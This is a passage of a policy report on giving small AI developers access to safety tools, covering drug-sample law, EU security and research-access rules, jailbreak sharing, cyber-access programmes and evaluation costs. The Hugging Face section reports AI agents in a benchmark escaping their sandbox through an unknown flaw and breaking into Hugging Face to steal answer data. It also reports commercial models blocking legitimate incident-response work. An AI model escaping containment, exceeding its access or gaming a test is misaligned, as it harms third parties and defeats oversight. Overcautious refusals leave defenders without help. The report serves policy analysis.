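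For AI tools, the dispute over quantity would mostly disappear, because a second copy of a program costs almost nothing. Self-declared eligibility would be a bigger problem for a test containing dangerous biological questions than it is for most pills. The FDA's authorisation is the better model for such tools, and the agency does not seem to use it to turn people away. Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* counted 60 authorisations and two denials since the act took effect. The count does not include developers who were discouraged from applying.

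Cox found almost no information on how many requests developers make under the act, how long they wait or how much they receive. The FDA used to publish a list of products for which generic companies had asked about access to samples. It removed the list after the act passed because, according to the FDA's *Access to Product Samples*, the list had served its purpose and the law now directs complaints to other parties. If anyone wanted to measure the act's effect, removing the list was a mistake, because it was the obvious starting point for a comparison.

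Receiving samples also does not guarantee that a generic reaches patients. According to Levy's *Amicus Therapeutics settles Galafold patent litigation with Teva*, a later patent settlement allows Teva to sell its version of Galafold only from 30 January 2037. That is almost 16 years after Amicus delivered the first packs.

### Making the supplier's consent unnecessary

Congress solved a related problem in the same act without requiring anyone to supply anything. Generic versions of the most tightly controlled drugs also need a safety programme, and a generic company originally had to negotiate a shared one with the brand company, which could prolong the talks while it kept the market to itself. Generic companies negotiated over Xyrem, a narcolepsy drug with sales of about a billion dollars, for three years without reaching agreement before the FDA would consider separate programmes.

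The act let generic companies propose their own safety programmes to the FDA from the start. The Washington Center reports that within a year the FDA had approved shared programmes for two products and a separate programme for a third. Before the act, only one generic company had negotiated a shared programme ahead of its product's approval. These numbers are small, but there is a convincing explanation for the change. Brand companies became more willing to cooperate once refusing no longer kept a competitor out.

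A small AI developer would gain similar bargaining power if a public body could provide a comparable test, because the frontier developer would then achieve little by refusing to share its own.

Copying the act's right to buy would be harder. The act uses a drug's wholesale price and yearly sales to limit what the developer pays and what the brand company can lose, but an internal safety test has no wholesale price or yearly sales. A monitoring system built for one company's servers may also be useless on another's until engineers adapt it, whereas a pill is the same product in any laboratory. A court can order a company to hand over software by a certain date, but it would find it much harder to decide whether the company had helped enough with the installation.

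### Security fixes for unpaid maintainers

Generic drug companies can hire lawyers, but many developers of open AI models and tools are volunteers or small academic groups. The European Union has written a duty that companies owe to people like them.

Manufacturers of routers, cameras and other connected products build them partly from free software. One volunteer may maintain a component that hundreds of companies use. If a company finds a security flaw in that component, it can fix its own product and tell nobody, which leaves the other companies' products vulnerable.

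The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, will forbid this. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component and address it in its own product. If the manufacturer has developed a fix, it must also share "the relevant code or documentation".

The volunteer has no duty in return, because the Act regulates people who supply products commercially, and publishing free software without making money from it does not count. Donations do not change this if the recipient does not intend to make a profit. Foundations and companies that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use have lighter duties, but no authority can fine them for a breach. A manufacturer that ignores its duty to a volunteer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide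 turnover, whichever is higher.

A company can therefore owe a duty to an unpaid project, at least on paper. The project does not have to be a certain size, sign a contract, apply or even know about the law. That last point matters because the Open Source Security Foundation found that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the Act and unready for it, as *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reports. The manufacturer has to contact the project, whereas small American employers had to claim their health insurance tax credit themselves.

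### What applies in December 2026

The duty to maintainers does not take effect until 11 December 2027, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, so nobody can measure its use before 2028.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They must give an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report later, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* lists the recipients as the national response team, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the product's users. The list does not include the volunteer who maintains the faulty component, so for another year the authorities may know about a flaw before the person best placed to fix it does.

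The duty to maintainers will not apply to most older products, even after it starts. The Act's general requirements cover a product that reached the market before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A router sold in 2026 could therefore stay in use for ten years without its manufacturer having any duty to maintainers over flaws found in it.

### Where the duty to maintainers may fail

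The Commission published guidance in 2026 that narrows the duty. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer need not report a flaw if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows about it. This spares volunteers who maintain widely used software from many duplicate reports. If 300 manufacturers reported the same flaw and each report took 20 minutes to read and answer, the maintainer would spend 100 hours on them.

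A manufacturer also need not report a flaw if the component has no maintainer, or if the manufacturer no longer relies on the original maintainer for new versions or fixes. These exceptions are harder to defend, because abandoned components are among those most in need of repair, and many companies could each repair the same one without sharing the fix. Once a manufacturer has released a security update, the Act requires it to publish information about the flaw. Other users would then learn about the flaw, but they might still have to write their own fix.

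Lawyers also disagree about what a manufacturer must share. Huehn, in *Upstreaming patches and the Cyber Resilience Act*, thinks the Act's purpose supports sharing the fix itself but admits that the wording is not conclusive. One of the Act's recitals supports this reading by referring to providing the maintainer with the applied fix. But the article itself refers to code *or* documentation, so a reluctant company could send a written description and argue that it had complied.

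The maintainer has to check even a complete fix, because a bad one would spread to every product that uses the component. The Act does not fund this work or oblige the maintainer to accept the fix. It does allow the Commission to set up voluntary programmes for attesting to the security of free software, and manufacturers could help finance them. That money might pay for an outside review, but not necessarily for a volunteer maintainer's time.

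The duty would help few AI developers in its present form. It applies only when one party uses the other's work, so a frontier developer would owe nothing to a start-up whose work it does not use. It also concerns cybersecurity, and a model that explains how to grow a pathogen has a serious flaw but probably not a vulnerability in the Act's sense. Still, the Act shows that a legislature can make the supplier responsible for finding the recipient, which suits recipients who have no time to apply.

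### Researchers who must pass a check

A supplier has better reasons to be cautious when it must hand over private data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers access to data for studying systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or children. Platforms and search engines count as very large if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

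Researchers apply to a national regulator, and the regulator of the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to approve them. If it does, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, and only on the grounds that it lacks access to the data or that sharing would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It cannot refuse on the basis of a researcher's earlier findings. If it asks for a change, it must propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides whether to accept the proposal.

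Researchers face a longer list of conditions. They must belong to a research organisation, such as a university or a nonprofit institute that mainly does research, and be independent of commercial interests. They must disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and need it for the project, and promise to publish the results free of charge. These conditions exclude freelance journalists, company researchers and campaign groups whose main work is not research. A separate provision covers data that is publicly visible on the platform, such as public posts. Researchers at other nonprofits can use this provision, but they too must be independent of commercial interests.

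That condition would work poorly for AI safety tools. It would admit a university group but exclude almost every start-up, because start-ups have a commercial interest in their own models. Access to dangerous tools should depend on whether the recipient can keep them secure and has a real model to test, whatever its motives.

The detailed rules for non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025. This report has no figure for how many requests have succeeded since then. Many of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so one Irish regulator decides a large share of the applications, and its staffing may affect access as much as the wording of the law.

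Access to public data has a longer but discouraging history. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made such access too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers, more than two years after the rules began to apply to X in August 2023. A researcher with a two-year grant could have run out of money by then, and would have received none of the fine. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, which should worry any company, but Article 40, unlike the CREATES Act, provides no award to the party that was kept waiting.

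### Fingerprints instead of the images

Some material is too harmful to share even with vetted people. Platforms that want to block known images of child sexual abuse therefore share digital fingerprints of them instead of copies.

Software reduces an image to a short string of digits, called a hash, and similar images get similar hashes. A platform compares the hash of each new upload with a list of hashes of known illegal images. PDQ, which Meta released for free in 2019, produces hashes of 256 binary digits, and its users commonly treat two images as a match if no more than 31 digits differ. Two random strings would differ in about 128 places, with a standard deviation of √(256 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 8, so a chance match between them is practically impossible. But the hashes of real photographs are not random, and unrelated photographs occasionally match.

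A small platform can get much of this free. Meta also publishes software that stores hashes and compares them. Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA, an older matching tool, free to qualifying organisations, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American nonprofit, shares lists of hashes with platforms. The network company Cloudflare scans its customers' images at no extra charge, without requiring them to install anything. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, shares its list with members, who pay fees that rise with company size.

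Terrorist content is harder to define, and access to the main shared database is more restricted. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017 to run it. Applicants have had to prohibit terrorist activity in their terms of service, be able to act on reports, publish regular transparency reports and commit publicly to human rights. The conditions are defensible because a careless member could use the database to remove lawful news or satire. But together they exclude platforms that tolerate extremists, which may host the most terrorist content, and one-person services that cannot produce a yearly report. Tech Against Terrorism, the nonprofit that also tests AI models, helps smaller platforms prepare for membership and alerts them to terrorist content it has found.

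Platforms that use the software still need staff to review uncertain matches, answer users' complaints and, in the United States, report apparent child sexual abuse material once the platform knows of it. False matches need not add much work. With 200,000 uploads a day and one false match in every 100,000, a reviewer would see two a day. Keeping staff available at all hours is more expensive. EU law gives hosting services of any size one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 full-time staff working 40 hours each, more than some small platforms employ in total.

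Fingerprints let a platform detect material without seeing the original, and a small AI developer would similarly want to run a safety test without seeing its dangerous questions. But fingerprints find only copies of known items. A language model can word the same dangerous answer in thousands of ways, so its developer needs a classifier that detects meaning, which makes more mistakes than fingerprint matching.

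The table compares the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Supplier | Recipient | Price | Remedy for refusal | Measured uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREATES Act | Brand drug companies | Developers of generics and similar products | At most the wholesale price | Court order, legal costs, award of up to the revenue earned during the delay | Two lawsuits by December 2024 and at least 60 FDA authorisations; no count of requests |
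| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13(6) | Manufacturers that find a flaw in a component | The component's maintainer, paid or unpaid | None stated | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | None yet; starts 11 December 2027 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Very large platforms and search engines | Vetted researchers; for public data, other nonprofit researchers too | None stated | Fines of up to 6% of turnover | No figure at hand |
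| Shared fingerprints | Technology companies and nonprofits | Platforms that meet each supplier's conditions | Often free; some membership fees | None, because sharing is voluntary | No figure at hand for small platforms |

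## Safety tools offered voluntarily, and who can get them

None of the AI laws described above requires a frontier developer to supply safety tools to an unrelated small developer, but companies, governments and nonprofits offer many tools voluntarily. Anyone can download test software and safety classifiers. Members of an industry association share among themselves collections of attacks on models. Frontier developers offer their best models for finding security flaws only to applicants they approve.

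### Tools that anyone can download

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is software for testing AI models, with ready-made parts for writing prompts, giving a model tools to use, holding long conversations and having one model grade another's answers. Outside programmers can add their own methods. The institute first published it in May 2024 and still maintains it. A September version, *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the software without paying a fee.

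The UK AI Security Institute says more than 50 contributors added to Inspect within months of its release, including frontier laboratories, other governments' safety institutes and major research organisations. Most of these are professional evaluators, so the figure is a poor measure of use by small companies. The institute has since published more of its working methods in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. In October 2026 it added Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did during a long test.

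The auditing software Petri is also open source, but developers must either pay for the models it uses as auditor and scorer or run those models themselves.

OpenAI's downloadable classifiers *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* and *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. OpenAI recommends them where a harm is too subtle for a small classifier and where a well-explained decision matters more than a fast one. Mistral's Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters, handles images as well as text and has the same licence. Ponak writes in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that Mistral built it to screen the data it uses to retrain its models and to moderate the inputs and outputs of the models in its Vibe product. Mistral therefore shared with other developers a tool it had made for itself, which the third draft of the European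 code would have required large signatories to do in some cases.

ROOST, which helped OpenAI release its classifier, is a nonprofit that began in February 2025 with $28 million in funding. It maintains two larger free tools. Osprey, which Discord donated, detects patterns of abuse on a platform as they happen. Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use it, according to ROOST's *Safety for Everyone*. ROOST reports that Osprey processes more than 50 million events a day. Coop gives human moderators a queue of flagged material and sends reports of child sexual abuse material to the American centre that collects them.

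Kyodo, a messaging platform with a small team, provides the best evidence that a small organisation uses any of these tools. In ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, Kyodo's chief executive credits Coop with transforming how the company protects children. Another adopter estimates that Coop cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95%, but that company has tens of millions of users. Both examples come from ROOST's own announcement, and running a platform is a different business from training a model. A start-up that sells a chatbot could use Coop in much the same way as Kyodo, but Coop would do little for an open-weight developer, which usually has no user messages to review.

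François (2025) wrote in *ROOST in Review* that some of the most urgently needed open-source components, especially for child safety, were still unavailable, and that small and mid-size teams were overloaded. In November 2026 ROOST began studying how accurately existing tools detect child sexual abuse material, so small teams may still have little independent evidence for choosing between them.

A small developer can get any of the published tools without applying. In the formula for reach, e and a are therefore close to 1 for these tools, so reach depends almost entirely on u, the share of developers who can and do use what they are offered. Contributor counts and download figures do not measure that share.

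### What the largest developers share with each other

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that large AI companies founded in 2023 and fund through membership fees. Its executive director listed six members in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. It must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of these models, have safety reviews that can delay or stop a release, and support outside research. It must also commit to taking part in the Forum's work and funding it for at least three years.

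The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. If open-weight models trail the closed frontier by six to twelve months, as Casper and colleagues estimate, the best of them would meet this definition or come close. Alibaba could probably satisfy the capability condition. Publishing weights doesn't rule out membership in the Forum, since Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are members and all publish weights.

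A small developer almost certainly could not join the Forum. The twelve-person company in Lyon has neither a frontier model nor the resources to build one. A university group that studies small models would be ineligible for the same reason, and the criteria refer throughout to member "firms". The second draft of the European code included a rule against exclusive membership, so it is doubtful that the Forum would have qualified as a way to share tools under that draft.

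In March 2025 the members agreed to exchange three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricts to member firms:

- vulnerabilities in models, including jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards;
- threats, such as groups trying to steal or manipulate a model;
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

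By February 2026 they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets on biological and cyber risks, with guidance on how a model should respond to questions that have both harmless and harmful uses.

This material would be very useful to a small developer. With a collection of 500 jailbreaks, for example, it could try them all on its own model in an afternoon and, if 60 worked, retrain the model against those. Without the collection, its engineers would have to discover the jailbreaks themselves or wait for users to do so.

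Limiting circulation is reasonable because attackers could use the same collection, and a group of six with a common legal agreement is much easier to trust than a much larger one. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. It also wants to develop resources for the wider safety community that are too sensitive to publish, and these might eventually reach small developers who pass a check. The update gives no date for this and no criteria for choosing recipients.

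### Who got into Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it decided not to release the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) let eleven outside launch partners use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

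Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After using these credits, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A modest job with 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens would cost $375, which most small companies could afford. These companies were not in the programme because Anthropic had not selected them.

The criteria became clearer in June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants from over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's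 cybersecurity agency were also admitted.

If access is scarce, it makes sense to start with the organizations where an attack would do the most harm. But hardly any small AI developers could meet that standard. The main exceptions would be small nonprofits and volunteers whose code runs inside many other organizations' products.

Mythos could help a small developer secure its servers against someone who wants to tamper with a model before release, but finding a flaw in a server does not show whether the model will explain how to grow a pathogen. The programme is more relevant to safety tooling as an example of how a frontier developer limits access to a dangerous tool. Anthropic has also named safety testers among the groups it wants to add.

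### Verification programmes that admit individuals

Anthropic widened access considerably on 6 October 2026, when it moved Glasswing's members into a larger scheme with three levels. Its *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved users Anthropic's strongest models with fewer of the safeguards that block security work.

| Level | Work covered | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
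|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test systems, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

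The company in Lyon could realistically get Defense Access. It would need a paid account, proof of registration and a description of its security work. It would also have to use multi-factor authentication and replace its access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require stronger authentication and stop accepting long-lived keys. An independent researcher can apply with a passport and a phone.

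Red Team Access would be much harder for the company to get. An in-house team must prove that its employer has a serious security programme, for example with a current security certificate or a bug bounty that has run for at least a year. Small testing firms have an easier route, but they need at least two testers with recognised qualifications and evidence of recent work.

OpenAI's scheme began in February 2026, and that spring OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, individuals and organisations can apply, and most approved users get a general model with more precise safeguards. Users need further approval for a model built for penetration testing. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and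 the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity field. A well-known security company can demonstrate that ability much more easily than a start-up can.

OpenAI forbids participants from using their access in products for customers. Anthropic allows some products and services after a separate approval, and generally requires participants to let it retain their data. The data requirement may deter a small AI developer, because a competitor would hold records of its security work.

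### When Hugging Face needed a model in a hurry

Hugging Face found in July 2026 that these restrictions can matter a lot. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with the usual safeguards switched off. About 1,200 agents escaped the test environment, according to Holland & Knight. Roughly 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

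According to OpenAI (2026), the environment had no direct internet connection, but the agents found a previously unknown flaw in the software that fetched packages for it. Once online, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers. They broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July and took parts of three private datasets. These contained solutions to a different benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026).

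Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Its investigators then turned to leading commercial models for help examining more than 17,000 recorded events. The logs contained real attack commands, so the models' safeguards blocked the requests as if they came from attackers. These models included Claude Opus and Fable, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

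The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and ran it on its own hardware. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, the analysis also did not send the stolen passwords and keys in the logs outside the company.

When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it still did not know who had attacked it. According to OpenAI's technical report, which also gives the date of the break-in, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access, more than a week after the attack.

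According to Republic World's *AI vs AI*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued that defenders in this position need near-frontier tools "within hours or even minutes" and cannot wait for a vetted application programme. He is right that applying during an attack takes too long. Even if Anthropic met its current two-day target, a company that applied on 11 July would have heard back on the 13th, when the break-in was ending. But companies can apply in advance, and approved ones should now meet fewer refusals because Defense Access covers incident response. Prior approval still would not have kept the stolen credentials in-house, and Anthropic warns that its safeguards may block some permitted work.

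Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Some of its supporters drew a broader lesson. Hugging Face had security staff and the hardware to run a large model. A company with twelve employees might have met the same refusals and had no fallback.

### The security case for restricting access

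Direct access to a model with advanced hacking skills is dangerous because someone who gets in by claiming to repair software can ask for a working attack instead. In June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. A week later, it launched Fable 5 with filters that sent risky requests to a weaker model, though they also diverted some legitimate security work.

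Restricting access also allows time to fix software flaws before similar models are widely available. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and thought they might release them without adequate safeguards. Glasswing's early partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. When Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes one, every small developer that uses the software benefits once the fix reaches it, even without joining Glasswing. However, Anthropic acknowledges that checking and patching flaws now take longer than finding them.

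A company can also share a model's results without sharing the model. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and list flaws with suggested repairs, but could not ask it for an attack. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software, and planned to put the model inside other companies' security products, which a small developer could buy much more easily than it could pass a review.

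Biological tests could work in the same way, with independent third parties holding the questions, as the European code's drafters suggested.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter in July arguing that defenders need open models comparable to the ones attackers use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders, open access could just as easily help attackers more. He wanted rigorous testing before release to settle the question. The Hugging Face incident supports the letter's point about defenders, but it can't show which side open models help more overall, because the attackers in that case were a closed developer's models with their safeguards turned off.

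### The case against letting suppliers choose

Selective access lets AI companies decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos. Unlike a large bank, a start-up usually has no staff who can do that.

Case-by-case selection is also too slow. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and Cybersecurity Dive concluded that the company could never enrol them all by hand. Glasswing added 150 organisations about eight weeks after its launch. At a rate of 150 every eight weeks, admitting 100,000 would take about a century. The October programme should be much faster, because most applicants need only an identity check and a few security controls.

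Choosing participants by how many people an attack could affect leaves the weakest defenders until last. Meserole warned Congress that automation would make it worthwhile to attack small, poorly funded organisations that previously weren't worth a skilled attacker's time. Small AI developers with valuable models and no security staff face the same problem.

Access can also end suddenly. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Governments can also intervene, as the United States did in June 2026 when it used export controls to restrict who could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer with a downloaded model does not face this risk but gives up some capability.

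Security concerns justify checking who receives dangerous tools, but not excluding developers because they are small. Anthropic now admits individual researchers to Defense Access after checking their identity and a description of their work. The Frontier Model Forum could use similar checks to share its less sensitive jailbreaks, particularly those its members have already fixed. A thief or a careless employee could still leak what is shared, so the most dangerous material would need stricter conditions.

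### Do companies need an antitrust exemption to share?

Frontier developers compete with each other, so competition law limits what they may agree to do. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and agreements solely to restrict output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most genuine collaborations by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

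In an essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for slowing the development of the most advanced models until safety research caught up. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and a footnote mentioned mediation or "waivers of antitrust restrictions". Holland & Knight explains that a court could see an agreement among competitors to slow down as a restriction on output, whatever its purpose. Sharing a safety test is different because each company can still decide what to build and when to sell it.

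A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff relates more directly to safety tools. According to NDTV Profit, it would give AI companies a narrow exemption to share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Its text had reportedly been added to the annual defence bill by mid-September. As described, the bill would allow this sharing but not require it, and it might not cover software or engineering help.

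Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was suspicious of such requests. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that large companies would be protecting themselves from new competitors. PYMNTS reports that some smaller technology companies have also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms.

Other officials doubted that companies needed an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, also thought existing laws were sufficient. OpenAI's Chris Lehane agreed that his company needed no waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety.

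Woodward alluded to a precedent from 2014, when the FTC and the Justice Department announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq, the policy concerned technical material, such as the signatures of known attacks and ways to defend against them, and not prices, output, customers or business plans. Information about jailbreaks and model vulnerabilities fits that description well, unlike release dates and limits on training.

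A policy statement is also weaker than an exemption because it does not stop private parties from suing. It describes how the agencies intend to enforce the law, and a court may find it persuasive. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the time of aicentral's 2026 review, *The "Safety" Cartel*. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law, and the Frontier Model Forum called for clearer frameworks and protections for responsible sharing in a 2026 issue brief.

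Still, the Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks and threat information since 2025 without an antitrust exemption, under an arrangement they designed to comply with the law. This is strong evidence that companies can already share at least this kind of material. Clearer guidance might persuade a cautious legal department to approve more sharing. But uncertainty about antitrust is a poor explanation for excluding small developers, because giving a start-up a test helps a potential competitor, which is normally good for competition.

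Exclusion is more likely to cause legal trouble. The aicentral commentary cites an argument from the publication ProMarket that Glasswing could breach Section 1, partly because members got exclusive access to a model far ahead of anything on public sale. No court has accepted this, and Anthropic's security reasons would count in its favour. But the risk of a breach gives a closed group some legal reason to admit smaller companies. Mondaq advises firms planning safety collaborations to assess whether the arrangement shuts others out. An exemption with no conditions on membership would weaken the incentive to admit smaller companies.

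## What small firms and academic groups need in order to use the tools

Software like Inspect is free to download, but a developer still has to pay for computation, decide which tests to run and employ someone who can interpret the results. When anyone can get a tool, these requirements largely determine take-up, which is u in the formula for reach. The easiest way to see them is to follow one evaluation from start to finish at a developer that is about to release a model.

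### Choosing the tests

Some well-known published tests are faulty. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. (An agent is a model with software that lets it carry out a task over many steps.) It also cites a review in which 12 of 17 agent benchmarks did not properly keep a set of tasks hidden from developers, so a high score might only reflect tuning to the test. Frontier developers employ people who know which tests to avoid, but an engineer at a small firm has to find out from papers or by wasting a run on a faulty test.

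People disagree about whether good tests exist for some risks. In its comments on the third draft of the European code, Hugging Face argued that of the four risks every signatory had to assess, only cyberattacks could be measured properly. For the other three, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, it said rich companies could produce loosely related results, while small and open developers who rely on shared science could not. It also called loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, a view that is hard to defend now that OpenAI's agents have escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's own systems, sixteen months after the comments. Its argument about small developers is stronger, because the makers of the most careful biological tests often restrict access to them.

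### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model may fail a dangerous task because it lacks the ability or because the tester used it badly. Much depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and memory and controls when it tries again. Hugging Face reports that on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, one agent solved 28.5% of the tasks for $2,828, while another solved 57.6% for $1,686. Higher spending on reasoning lowered accuracy in most of the runs it describes. A small developer therefore can't make up for inexperience by buying more computation, and if it stops testing after one scaffold performs poorly, it may conclude that a dangerous model is safe.

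Open-weight developers also need to know what their model can do after someone retrains it. Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A single attempt is weak evidence, though, because the result depends on the training data, learning rate, number of steps and method. Trying every combination of four datasets, five learning rates and three methods would take 60 attempts. At $50 each, that is only $3,000, but the developer would then have to test 60 altered models. Two recent toolkits automate part of this work, but neither covers the full range of attacks.

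### Paying for computation

The best public accounts of testing costs come from a project described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 attempts at individual tasks, for about $40,000, or roughly $490 for each model on each benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) later collected the cost of individual runs on seven of the benchmarks.

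| Benchmark | What the agent does | Median cost of a run | Highest cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | Fixes software bugs | $163 | $1,600 |
| CoreBench Hard | Reproduces published research | $66 | $510 |
| GAIA | Answers questions using tools | $140 | $2,829 |
| Mind2Web | Uses websites | $276 | $1,610 |
| SciCode | Writes scientific programs | $67 | $625 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Serves airline customers | $22 | $180 |
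| USACO | Solves programming contest problems | $56 | $276 |
| All seven | | $790 | $7,630 |

These benchmarks measure ability rather than safety, but a test of whether an agent can break into a server works in much the same way, so their prices are a reasonable guide to what such a test would cost. Tests that require the agent to do research cost more. One evaluation on PaperBench, where an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500.

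Each figure in the table is for a single run, and one run is not enough for a safety decision. If a model succeeds at a hacking task one time in ten, it will usually look harmless in a single attempt, but an attacker who tries eight times has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of at least one success. Running everything eight times would have raised the leaderboard's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000.

Researchers have found ways to cut these costs, but the savings are smaller for safety tests. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and still ranked agents almost correctly. Predictions of the agents' scores were much less reliable, and a developer needs the score, not the rank, to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a more promising method, which predicts from the early part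 of an attempt whether it will succeed and stops the attempt if the answer is clear. It largely preserved each agent's success rate on three ordinary benchmarks, but it might miss a rare success at a dangerous task.

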